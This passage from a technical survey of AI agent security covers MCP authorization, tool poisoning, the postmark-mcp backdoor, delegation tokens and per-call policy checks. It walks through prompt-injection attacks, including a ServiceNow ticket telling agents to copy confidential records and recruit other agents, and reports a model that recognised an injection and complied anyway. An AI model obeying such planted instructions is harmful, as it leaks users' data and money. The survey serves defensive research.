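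OAuth records the user's consent when she grants access, but the agent may make hundreds of calls afterwards. Dissanayaka leaves the software around the agent to check that each action still matches what the user wanted. MCP also doesn't specify whether the host or the server should ask the user to approve a call. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 32 of 41 popular open-source hosts and development kits had no approval step by default. Some server developers expect the host to ask. One database server requests confirmation through the host before deleting a database, but deletes it anyway if the host cannot relay the request.

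The flow also leaves delegation largely unspecified. Because token passthrough is banned, each further service requires a separate token, but what that token records about the user and her assistant depends on the authorization server that issues it. MCP also doesn't define a standard record of why a host admitted a server. The July revision documents a way to carry trace identifiers in requests, which can help investigators match log entries but doesn't create the logs.

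### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning means planting instructions in a tool's description. The attack may work even if the poisoned tool never runs. For example, a weather tool's description could contain instructions for the model to read a file of passwords and send it out with another server's web tool.

Shaikh and Montaruli tested this with 45 attack scenarios, 18 models and 12 setups. Eleven setups used frameworks, the software libraries developers build agents with, and one called OpenAI's API directly. Each test connected an agent to two servers, an honest one with file and web tools and a malicious one with poisoned text. The agent had a harmless task and access to a folder containing a planted secret.

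Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the tests that produced a verdict. The researchers' web server received the secret in 12.1% of successful attacks and a request without the secret in another 23%. In the remaining 64.9%, the agent made a call that the attacker wanted. Many of those calls went to the malicious server's tools, which only simulated sending data. A real attacker would have received whatever data the agent included in those calls.

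Attack success depended far more on the model than on the framework. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Fable 5 (0.4%) and most often against Amazon Nova Pro (49.7%). In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection and then made the call anyway. The scenarios used prepared texts, so an attacker who tailored the wording to one model might succeed more often.

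Nine of the twelve setups had attack success rates between 23% and 26%. None deliberately checked descriptions for malicious instructions or compared a server's latest tool list with its previous one. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6%, largely because it refuses two tools with the same name, and some of the attacks imitated an honest tool's name. AG2's rate was 4.6%, but mainly because it rarely completed the outgoing call.

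The researchers reported their findings in five disclosures to four vendors, who rejected all five. A scanner for suspicious descriptions would help somewhat. The one the researchers tested rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios, but also 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions.

### A tool that changed after approval

Approving a server once is not enough, because its developer can change it later. Security researchers call this a "rug pull". The best-known case is postmark-mcp, a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript software. It let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service, but Postmark was not involved in the package.

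According to Postmark, the attacker built trust over 15 versions and then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16. The backdoor secretly sent an outside server a copy of every email that agents sent through the package. Koi Security, the vendor that found the backdoor, traced it to a single added line. The Hacker News (2025) dates the release to 17 September 2025 and reports that the developer later deleted the package. By then, users were downloading it about 1,500 times a week, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*.

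A user who had carefully inspected any of the first 15 versions would have found no backdoor. Comparing tool descriptions before and after the update that added it would probably not have revealed it, because the theft was in the code. Staying on an inspected version would have avoided the backdoor, but the user would have to inspect each update or go without its security fixes.

### Permission manifests

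*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each MCP server a manifest, a list of permissions like the one an Android app has. The permissions come from a fixed set that includes reading files, writing files, running commands and contacting the network. The user then approves the details, such as which folder the server may read and which website it may contact.

AgentBound runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that includes only the approved folders and settings. A firewall blocks every web address that hasn't been approved. If the agent tries to add a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the server. The server's developer doesn't have to change any code.

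Most servers have no manifest, so the researchers used language models to write one for each of 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review, but 74% of the developers never replied. The researchers report an accuracy rate of 80.9%, which appears to be based on 21 clear verdicts, 17 accepting the manifest and four rejecting it.

In a more informative check, two of the researchers wrote manifests for 48 servers by hand, and the automatic versions agreed with 96.5% of their individual decisions. This figure overstates how well the automatic method works, because most servers need only a few permissions and it is easy to agree that they don't need the others. The two manifests were identical for 28 of the 48 servers. Most of the differences were permissions that the automatic version had left out, which is more likely to break a server than to expose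 the user.

In the security tests, AgentBound stopped a server from stealing a private key. It also blocked two servers, for maps and weather, that secretly switched to a different web address. In a public collection of ten deliberately vulnerable servers, it could prevent the attacks on six but not on three, and the result for the last one depended on the attack.

The attacks AgentBound missed either stayed within the server's permissions or affected only the model. In one, a time server's description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made with another server's tool. AgentBound allowed this because the transfer tool stayed within its permissions. It would probably also have allowed the postmark-mcp theft, since the package needed permission to send email and the attacker only added a recipient.

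The protection added at most a few hundred milliseconds when a server started, and less than a millisecond on average to each operation afterwards. The approvals may be a larger burden, because a user whose server needs a different folder each time has to approve each one.

### Checking servers before use

Manifests limit what a server can do on the machine, but they don't determine which servers or tools a host should use. *ETDI* (2025) addresses part of this problem by proposing to secure tool definitions with OAuth and check access against signed policies, which can depend on the time of day or the user's previous actions.

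Metere describes a working system from the company Enclawed. A tool server publishes a signed document stating the highest sensitivity level of data it may handle. Before using the server, the host checks that the signature matches a trusted key, that the signer may approve that level, and that the level is high enough for the task. The host keeps a separate list of permitted tools for each server and records every decision in a log designed to reveal tampering.

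The list of tools is useful even without the signed document. Enclawed describes an agent meant to use Google's Gmail server, which publishes no such document. The operator could still allow the agent to search messages and create drafts while blocking every other tool. If an injected instruction told the agent to call a tool that deletes the mailbox, the host would refuse the call before contacting Google.

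The system blocked every attempted evasion and forged document in Enclawed's own tests, which is encouraging but not independent evidence. It also doesn't control what an admitted server does inside a permitted tool. The postmark-mcp package could have stayed on such an allowlist after the update, because agents were still using it to send email.

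## Passing authority along a chain of agents

A host that has checked its tool servers may also hand part of a job to another agent, which needs some authority to do it. Suppose Omar asks his company's travel assistant to arrange a conference trip for at most $2,000. The assistant asks a hotel agent to find a room, and the hotel agent asks a booking agent to reserve it. The hotel service at the end of this chain must be able to determine whom the booking agent is acting for and how much it may spend.

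### One handover, then another

Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, sets out the standard behind the `sub` and `act` fields described earlier. If the authorization server's policy allows the delegation, the assistant receives a token with fields like these:

```
{
  "sub": "omar",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-assistant" },
  "aud": "hotel-agent",
  "scope": "hotels.search hotels.book"
}
```

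If the assistant sends the server only Omar's token, without one for itself, the new token names only Omar, and the result is impersonation.

The hotel agent receives this token with its instructions and exchanges it in turn. In the new token, the `act` field names the hotel agent and contains the previous `act` field:

```
{
  "sub": "omar",
  "act": {
    "sub": "hotel-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "travel-assistant" }
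  },
  "aud": "booking-agent",
  "scope": "hotels.book"
}
```

The booking agent repeats the step and gets a token for the hotel service that names all three agents, with itself outermost.

The hotel service can read this whole list, but the standard requires it to base its decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor, which is the booking agent. Earlier actors are "informational only". The service can therefore cap the booking agent's spending, but it must not refuse a booking because the travel assistant is listed as an earlier actor. Java's stack check, by contrast, blocked a request if any caller lacked permission.

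With this rule, the hotel service doesn't need a trust policy for every agent in Omar's company. But if an attacker takes over the travel assistant, the service can't refuse a booking just because the assistant's name is in the token. The authorization server has to stop the chain earlier by declining to issue the next token.

The list is also only as reliable as the authorization server's checks. The standard requires the server to validate both tokens it receives, but not to check that they belong to the same job. A compromised agent could present Omar's token together with another agent's token from an unrelated job. Because both tokens are genuine, the server might issue a new one recording a handover that never happened. An optional field, `may_act`, can name the agent allowed to act for Omar. This reduces the risk, but the field identifies only the agent, not the job.

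Several people have proposed drafts to fill these gaps. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for extending, disclosing or validating a chain across several exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent form for the `act` field across different token types. Both are individual proposals, so developers cannot assume that other companies' software will support them.

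### Each agent gets less than the one before

Naming the agents in a chain doesn't limit what they can do. That takes attenuation, which means that each agent's authority is a subset of the authority of whoever delegated to it:

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃

Here A₀ is what Omar may do, and A₁ to A₃ are what the three agents may do. The same rule applies to limits, much as in AgentCap, and the number of handovers remaining must fall by at least one each time.

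| | Travel assistant | Hotel agent | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Search and book flights and hotels | Search and book hotels | Book one named hotel |
| Spending limit | $2,000 | $600 | $540 |
| Expires at | 11:00 | 10:30 | 10:10 |
| Handovers remaining | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The hotel agent could not give the booking agent $700, permission to book flights, or a token that lasts until 10:45. The booking agent has no handovers left, so it has to make the reservation itself.

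A set is a subset of itself, so the assistant could pass its entire $2,000 to the hotel agent without breaking the rule. Token Exchange doesn't have even this rule. Jones describes a narrower token as one possible result and leaves the choice to the authorization server's policy. An agent can also easily ask for too much by accident, because a request covers every listed scope at every listed service. For example, an agent that needs to read a calendar and write a hotel booking might list `read` and `write` with both services, and so also request permission to change the calendar.

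Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, has infrastructure outside the model calculate the narrower authority, so that an agent cannot choose it. A scope has four parts: permitted resources (R), permitted types of action (A), permitted classes of data (D), and combinations of actions that the system forbids (X). At each handover, the system combines the delegator's scope with a scope fixed for the new agent's role:

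S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The permissions intersect, so they can only shrink. The prohibitions add up, so a later agent cannot drop one.

The system also gives each chain a budget for potential damage. Every resource has a score between 0 and 1, and an agent can reach a permitted resource only if its score fits within the remaining budget. Suppose an agent with a ceiling of 0.8 has used 0.3, which leaves 0.5, and it creates a sub-agent with a ceiling of 0.6. If the sub-agent started with nothing used, it would have 0.6 available, more than its parent. The sub-agent therefore inherits the 0.3 its parent has used, so it has only 0.3 left. Muruaga proves that, under this condition, no agent can reach more than the agent that delegated to it.

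### ServiceNow agents that recruited one another

A company can give every agent modest tools and still get no attenuation if a new agent takes its rights from the user instead of from the agent that called it. AppOmni, a security company, has published an account by Aaron Costello of an attack like this on Now Assist, the AI system in ServiceNow's business software. Costello carried it out as a test:

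1. He created a user with few rights, who could open support tickets but couldn't read other people's.
2. As that user, he opened a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy the text of another ticket into this one. If the agent couldn't do this itself, it should look for other agents that could.
3. An administrator used an agent that reads and categorises tickets, and it read the description.
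4. It recruited a record-management agent, which could read and update many kinds of records and copied the other ticket's text.
5. The user with few rights opened his own ticket and read the confidential text.

By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who started the interaction, who in this case was the administrator. ServiceNow also grouped agents deployed to the same channel into one team and let them discover each other. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email records out of the system.

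ServiceNow told Costello that these behaviours were intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello called this alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" (The Hacker News, 2025).

A token with nested actors would not have prevented the theft. It would have correctly recorded that the record agent was acting for the administrator after a handover from the categorising agent. The administrator was entitled to read both tickets, so the request would still have passed. Attenuation would have stopped the theft if the categorising agent had started with access to only one ticket, because it could not have passed on access to the other.

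Costello recommends having a person approve each use of a powerful tool, since the attack works only when the tools run without supervision. He also recommends small teams whose agents can do only one job. The account promotes monitoring software for agents that AppOmni sells, but neither recommendation requires it. Separate teams are a crude form of attenuation, because they limit the damage to what the agents on one team can do together.

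### Chains that split and join

In the chains described so far, each agent has one parent and one child. Surapani and colleagues note that real delegation can also branch, merge, or pass between equals.

When an agent passes authority to several others, their combined limits can exceed its own. If Omar's assistant can spend $2,000 and gives a flight agent and a hotel agent $1,500 each, both handovers satisfy the subset rule because each limit is below $2,000. Together, though, the two agents can spend $3,000. The assistant could divide the money in advance, for example $1,400 for flights and $600 for the hotel, but then cheap flights would not free up money for a better room. A shared counter keeps the total within $2,000 without fixing the split, but the agents must contact it before every payment.

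A system can also miss a forbidden combination of actions if it checks two requests before recording either. For example, one sub-agent might ask to read a confidential file just as another asks to send an email. Muruaga's proof that his system blocks such combinations therefore assumes that the system admits actions one at a time.

The nested `act` field cannot fully represent branches that merge, because each level holds only one actor. Suppose the flight and hotel agents both pass their results to an itinerary agent, which may need to change either booking. The token can identify only one of those two agents as the previous actor. If Omar is sharing a room with a colleague, the token also has only one `sub` field for two users. A complete record would need a graph in which a handover can have several parents.

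It is also unclear what the itinerary agent should be allowed to do. Giving it only the rights its parents share would be safe but useless here, because one parent may change only flights and the other only hotels. Giving it all the rights of both parents would stay within what the assistant could do, but it would let an instruction hidden in a hotel's message cancel the flight. It is probably better to give the itinerary agent two separate tokens and have software outside the model decide which one each call may use. This works only if that software can tell which branch a call belongs to.

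### Who issues the narrower authority

There are three main ways to build a chain.

| Construction | Who must be online at a handover | Who can narrow the authority | What the verifier learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at a central server | The server | The server, usually at an agent's request | The user, the current agent, and any history the server included |
| Token narrowed by its holder | Only the agent handing over | Any holder | The restrictions, but not necessarily who added them |
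| Signed delegation credentials | Only the party handing over | Each party, for the next one | Who delegated what to whom, with a signature for each step |

A central server can refuse a handover or apply a new policy immediately, but the agents cannot delegate while it is down. Tokens that the holder can restrict, such as the macaroons described earlier, let agents delegate without the server, but a limit such as "refundable rooms only" works only if the hotel service has a rule for checking it.

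With signed delegation credentials, each party signs a statement that names the recipient, the permissions and the expiry time. The verifier follows the signatures back to the user and checks that no step added authority. This requires a list of trusted keys, which is hard to establish when the agents belong to different companies. The chain also shows the verifier how those companies divide up their work. Prasad and colleagues propose several profiles, including ones that disclose the full chain, part of it, or only the current actor.

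South and colleagues proposed extending OAuth for agent delegation in 2025. According to a review by Surapani and colleagues, the proposal calls for systems to authenticate, authorize and audit each delegation, and to translate permissions written in everyday language into access settings that people can check. The review also describes the Agent Identity Protocol, an early proposal in which every agent in the chain receives a bounded token and evidence of how that token was derived.

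*Delegation Without Trust* compares nine standards and token formats with eight requirements for secure delegation and finds that none meets them all. Token Exchange can record the chain of delegation, but it only partly supports narrowing authority and does not tie a token to one agent. Macaroons support both a traceable chain and narrowing, but only partly tie a token to its holder. These ratings are the researchers' reading of the specifications, but they suggest that a working system will have to combine several standards, and no standard yet describes how to combine them for agents.

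### Two standards in progress

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, is working on two relevant drafts. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a token for requests that pass through many services inside one organisation. When a request arrives from outside, the entry point exchanges the request's access token for a transaction token at a central service. In the draft's example, a customer buys 100 Microsoft shares, and the token records the customer, the action, the stock and the quantity. The token lasts six minutes.

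Every service along the way must pass the token on unchanged, so a compromised service cannot turn 100 shares into 1,000 without breaking the signature. This also means that no service can narrow the token's permissions for the next one. The agents contact the central service once per transaction instead of once per handover. This design suits a purchase whose details are settled at the start, but it suits Omar's trip less well, because nobody knows the hotel or the price until the hotel agent has searched. The token's required fields name the service that requested it but not the services that later pass it on. A proposed extension, IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), adds one field for the agent and another for the person or system that started it.

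Transaction tokens work only inside one trust domain, a group of systems with common security controls. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) proposes a method for reaching another company's application that relies on the employer's identity provider, the service staff use to log in to their applications. An application uses proof of the employee's identity to obtain an access token for the other company's service, provided that the service already accepts logins from the same identity provider. The method, informally called Cross-App Access, is also a form of central exchange. It helps an agent cross from one application to another, but an agent delegating to a stranger's agent still needs an identity provider that both sides trust.

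Neither draft was a finished standard when its status was last recorded. On 21 August 2026, Transaction Tokens had working group consensus and was waiting for a write-up before going to the IETF's steering group, with a target of December. The draft by Parecki and colleagues was still a working group document on 21 May, which is an earlier stage. According to IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), the steering group had approved a related draft on carrying identity and authorization between domains by June, and that draft was waiting for publication.

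### Testing what a captured agent can do

Two papers from August 2026 test delegation assuming that an attacker can take over an agent. *Delegation Without Trust* comes from VotalAI, which sells agent security software. The paper treats the authorization servers, the enforcement points and the system that proves each agent's identity as trusted, and the models as untrusted.

The researchers examined three popular agent frameworks and MCP for four threats: misuse of a legitimate permission, reuse of a stolen token, use of permissions beyond the task, and capture of a sub-agent. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's July 2026 authorization specification. By default, the three frameworks prevented none of the four threats. MCP's audience check partly prevented reuse of stolen tokens. The frameworks' lack of protection is less serious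 than it sounds, because none is presented as an authorization system and developers can add their own checks.

VotalAI proposes a broker, a program of about 160 lines that handles every handover and tool call. It issues a narrower, short-lived token tied to the receiving agent's identity. In the researchers' tests, the broker blocked all four threats, resisted 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. They also simulated 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A captured sub-agent could perform all 8,100 with an ordinary shared credential, but an average of only 1.5 behind the broker.

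The last comparison mainly confirms that the broker enforces the limits it receives, because 1.5 is the average size of the task in the simulation. In a real company, somebody would have to write limits that tight. The tests also used no live model, and VotalAI has not released the code. A broker decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, which suggests that the calculation itself will not slow agents down. One attack succeeded, as the researchers expected. An attacker who could present another agent's identity was able to use that agent's stolen token.

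Muruaga, an independent researcher, trusts more components: the identity provider, the policy engine, the gateway that carries out its decisions, the signed policies, the approval service and the log. He assumes an attacker can fully control one agent, tool server or other party in the chain. Only 99 of the paper's 3,154 test cases concern delegation chains, which had two to eight handovers. The system gave the expected answer in all 99, allowing 23 requests and refusing 76. Because the scenarios are Muruaga's own, they are better evidence that the software follows its design than that the design would withstand a determined attacker.

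The other results come mostly from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the simulated tasks that Suresh and Gao also used. In the AgentDojo tests, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, so the outcome didn't depend on whether the attack could get a model to make that call.

| Attack | Succeeded without the system | Succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
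| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The zeros are good evidence for a rule against dangerous combinations, but they provide little evidence about narrowing authority from agent to agent. The rule also depends on a complete list of forbidden pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent policy, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded. Much of the direct harm remained because the system checks the type of action and the resource, but leaves details such as the amount or recipient to other software.

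The protection also reduced the share of 949 attacked AgentDojo tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated a person granting approvals and by 13.9 points when it refused every action that needed approval. Muruaga has published his code and data.

### Cancelling authority further down

Suppose Omar cancels his trip at 10:05, after the booking agent has received its token. The company revokes the travel assistant's token, but this doesn't necessarily affect the booking agent's token. As Jones explains, an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. An authorization server can pass a revocation down the chain, but the standard leaves this to each implementation.

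A chain of exchanges can also extend how long authority lasts. Under Token Exchange, the old token's expiry time may influence the new one's, but the new token doesn't have to expire first. If every new token lasts five minutes and each agent exchanges its token just before it expires, a chain of three tokens can last up to fifteen minutes. The attenuation rule prevents this by requiring every child token to expire no later than its parent. Transaction Tokens allow an exception, in which the central service lets a transaction token outlive the access token it came from. Tulshibagwale and colleagues advise the service to consider whether the transaction token's short lifetime makes up for the risk.

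Every tool call goes through VotalAI's broker, which checks for revocation each time, so it can revoke a token and all its descendants. One of the 11 attacks it resisted was an attempt to use the child of a revoked token. Macaroons keep the original identifier when a holder narrows them, so a service can revoke all the copies at once. To revoke only the hotel branch, the service would need a restriction that identifies that branch.

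Services in different companies may not share a broker, and Surapani and colleagues list revocation across several handovers among the open problems. Short-lived tokens are the usual substitute for revocation, though an agent can do a lot in two minutes, and revocation won't undo a booking it has already made. A token can also remain valid after its task is finished if no one revokes it. Or it can expire halfway through a long job, and the agent then has to ask for a new one without a clear record of why it needed the first.

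### Narrower permissions and the original purpose

An agent can receive the right permissions and still do the wrong thing. Omar might tell the assistant that he needs a refundable room because the conference may be cancelled. The assistant tells the hotel agent to find a room under $600, and the hotel agent tells the booking agent to reserve the cheapest one. The booking agent reserves a non-refundable room for $540. Nobody attacked the chain, and every agent stayed within its limits, but the assistant didn't pass on that Omar needed a refundable room, or why.

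Surapani and colleagues describe the same loss in security terms. When one agent summarizes a task for another, the final call may carry a valid credential yet have little connection to what the user authorized. In their example, a user asks for a summary of some invoices, and a finance sub-agent makes a payment because the handover dropped the read-only limit.

Alice's assistant could avoid that mistake by authorizing a payments sub-agent to send no more than $480 to one payee. A hidden instruction that reached the sub-agent could not then make it send $4,800. But the assistant itself may move up to $5,000. If its model sets the sub-agent's authority after reading the invoice, it could authorize a $4,800 payment to the stranger, and that would also be a valid subset of the assistant's authority.

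Muruaga tries to preserve the purpose with a statement of intent that lists the expected resources and actions. The statement is fixed at the start of the session, and no model can change it. The system checks every call against it, whichever agent makes the call. The statement is coarse, however, and 14 of the 18 attacks that still succeeded in his AgentDojo tests used the same type of action as the user's real task. If the task involves creating one calendar event, the system cannot distinguish the user's event from the attacker's.

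The person who made the request is better placed to notice the difference. Surapani and colleagues suggest letting agents use narrow tokens for low-risk reading, and asking the user to approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. They also warn that frequent approval requests lead people to grant broad, remembered approvals, which would give the agents back the authority that each handover had removed.

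## Checking each call before it runs

The limits on a token or a handover cap what an agent may do, but something still has to compare each call with those limits before it runs. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle complete mediation, meaning that a system should check every access when it happens instead of checking a program once and trusting it afterwards. An agent can receive a credential, read an invoice and change its plan within a minute, so a check at the start is a poor guide to its later calls. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that a system should decide on authority at each tool call.

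### Deciding and enforcing

A check has two parts. A policy decision point compares the call with the rules and returns "allow" or "deny". An enforcement point sits between the agent and its tools, sends each call to the decision point, and lets through only the calls that the decision point allows. One program can do both jobs, but a wrong rule leads to wrong decisions, while enforcement fails if a call can reach the tool without going through the enforcement point.

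*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent runtime built on this separation, in which the model only proposes actions and the host application authorizes them. The paper claims no formal guarantee of safety, only that this makes an agent easier to control and inspect.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) lists three places for the enforcement point: inside the agent's own software, in a separate program on the same machine, or at a central gateway. Any of them works if every call that can change something goes through it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers its system both as a library inside the agent and as a proxy outside it. The proxy needs no change to the agent's code, but it misses calls to tools built into the agent, because those calls never leave the agent.

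### Allowing a tool and allowing a call

Many agent frameworks let a developer choose which tools the model can see. This controls whether the agent can make payments at all, but not whether it may pay a particular amount to a particular account. The tool's input schema doesn't control that either, because it can reject a malformed account number but can't distinguish a supplier's account from a stranger's when both numbers have the same format.

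In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, published an audit of three popular sets of agent software. He read specific versions of their public source code to see what happens between the model's request and the tool's execution. In particular, he looked for a check of the argument values that fails closed, meaning it refuses the call if no rule allows it or if the check itself breaks down.

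| Software | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | The tool exists and, in common cases, the input has the right format | Whether these values are allowed; human approval is an optional add-on |
| LlamaIndex | The tool exists | Whether these values are allowed; human approval depends on the tool's author |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The action is on a fixed list and within the API key's scope | Limits on the amount, customer or destination of a payment |

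None of the three had such a check by default. Mellafe Zuvic does not call this a vulnerability in the software, since each project leaves the check to the developer who uses it. He also did not examine Stripe's remote server, which may add its own checks. The Stripe result is still the most worrying, because that toolkit is designed to move money.

To show the consequence, he gave LangChain a fixed request to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain's normal code carried it out on a simulated payment system. The fixed request stood in for a misled model's output, so the demonstration shows only how the framework handles such a request. In his separate tests of 27 models, the twelve cheaper ones attempted unauthorized actions in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the fifteen flagship models. Companies that choose a cheap model for high-volume work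 may therefore need the missing check most.

### ScopeGate and its small tests

Mellafe Zuvic's own check, ScopeGate, applies these tests to each call in order:

1. Deny the call if the policy doesn't list the tool.
2. Deny it if an argument with a list of permitted values, such as a payout account, has any other value.
3. For payments and refunds, deny it unless the amount is an ordinary number between zero and a ceiling.
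4. If the tool needs an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request, deny the call when a trusted key is missing.
5. Allow the call only if it has passed everything above, and deny it if an error occurs along the way.

No language model is used in the decision. Mellafe Zuvic also requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. Otherwise, the same injected text that changes the account in the call could also add that account to the permitted list.

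ScopeGate refused the payout change that LangChain had carried out. It also stopped all 48 prepared attack calls, which included look-alike letters, invisible characters and malformed amounts. In another test, a language model played the attacker for 40 rounds, receiving the reason for each refusal before trying again. ScopeGate refused all 29 of its unauthorized attempts. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls.

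These numbers are too small to establish a failure rate. A check that wrongly refused one harmless call in five would still allow ten in a row about 11% of the time. The person who wrote the defence also chose the 48 attacks, so they are not a sample of what attackers do. A comparison with a fixed list should refuse everything not on it, so the tests mostly show whether the code does what its author intended.

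One of the prepared attacks exposed a mistake in an early version of ScopeGate, which refused a payment only if its amount was greater than the ceiling. Computers have a special value, "not a number", for which every such comparison is false, so a payment with that value as its amount passed. ScopeGate now requires the amount to be a finite number in the permitted range.

The audit is stronger evidence than the ScopeGate tests, because anyone can read the same versions of the source code. It also agrees with VotalAI's finding that agent frameworks leave authorization to developers. The ten harmless calls are the weakest part of the tests, because they were chosen to fit the policy. When a check like this refuses legitimate work, the usual cause will be a wrong policy, and these calls cannot show how often that happens.

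### A language for rules

Shi and colleagues propose Progent, a small policy language that can express more than ScopeGate's short list of settings. A rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet a condition, and specifies a fallback for calls it blocks. A condition can compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list, match a text pattern, or combine such tests with "and", "or" and "not".

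For Alice's errand, two rules would be enough:

```
forbid send_payment
  when { not (amount <= 1000) },
  fallback return "Amount too large"

allow send_payment
  when { account = "(the supplier's account number)"
         and amount <= 480 },
  fallback return "Payment not allowed"
```

When the model requests a payment, Progent collects the rules for `send_payment` and tries the forbid rules before the allow rules. The first rule whose condition holds decides the outcome, and if none holds, Progent blocks the call. The hidden line's $4,800 payment meets the condition of the forbid rule, so Progent refuses it. Without that rule, Progent would still refuse the payment, because it fails both parts of the allow rule and no other rule allows it. The forbid rule is useful because it would still block the payment if somebody later added a careless allow rule.

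The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message to the model. Shi and colleagues normally return a message, so the agent can continue with the rest of its task. For example, it can still pay the supplier after a payment to a stranger is blocked.

Rules this narrow have to change with the task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in her inbox. Progent's first policy allows only a search for that message. Once the agent reads the list, it needs more tools, because it has to summarize recent emails and post the summary to her Slack account. One of those emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Following either the to-do list or the injected instruction would require wider permissions, and both are text the agent has read.

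A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent works. Progent then uses a solver, a program that can settle logical questions exactly, to look for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an update from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other update needs approval, so a misled model cannot widen the agent's permissions unless a person approves the change or a setting allows it. The solver cannot determine whether the change is legitimate. Permission to post the summary and permission to forward the inbox both count as expansions, and the approver has to distinguish them.

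Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the writer of policies:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Policy written at the start and never changed | 2.5% |
| Policy updated, with every expansion accepted | 1.0% |
| A careful reviewer checks the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On another collection, Agent Security Bench, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

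The 1.0% result is impressive, but it does not test the guarantee about expansions, because the researchers accepted every expansion to represent a careless user. The result therefore depends on GPT-4o writing good policies, including after it has read the attacker's text. Attacks aimed at the policy writer raised the success rate only slightly. In the last row, the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never accept a malicious payee. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so a real reviewer would have less to read than with a prompt for every call, but could still make mistakes.

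### Who writes the rules

A single fixed policy works badly because a developer knows what each tool does but not what users will ask for. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) compared fixed policies with ones written for each task. They gave an agent 20 office tasks involving files and email, and averaged the results over five attempts.

| Policy | Tasks completed | Refused inappropriate actions |
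|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, forbids only deletion | 12.2 of 20 | No |
| Fixed, forbids every change | 0 of 20 | Yes |
| Written by a model for each task | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |

An administrator knows the organisation's rules and can set limits that hold for every task. Progent supports this with layered policies, in which a lower layer cannot allow a call that a higher layer forbids. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes hand-written Progent policies as error-prone, even with Progent's tools for checking them.

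Users know what they want, but they tend to write rules that save them trouble. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), almost half of active command-line users of its coding agent had written a rule letting some shell commands run without asking them. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program. Such a rule looks specific but allows almost anything, since a short Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

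The per-task policies in Tsai and Bagdasarian's test came from Conseca, a Google research prototype. A language model reads the user's request along with facts the developer has decided to trust, such as the user's name, email addresses and file names. It then writes a condition for each tool, and a short explanation that a person can check. Ordinary code enforces the conditions. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy allowed the agent to send emails with "urgent" in the subject from the user to work addresses, and forbade it to delete anything.

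The researchers also planted an email asking the reader to forward every message about urgent security problems to a particular employee. An agent with no policy forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to do what her urgent emails said. This result is encouraging, but the researchers tested only one such message and wrote the tasks themselves.

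Tsai and Bagdasarian name two basic limits. The policy can only be as good as the model's understanding of the task and what the user wants. The model also cannot plan for information it isn't allowed to read. For example, if the user asks the agent to do whatever her manager's email requests, the model has to decide which actions to permit without seeing the email.

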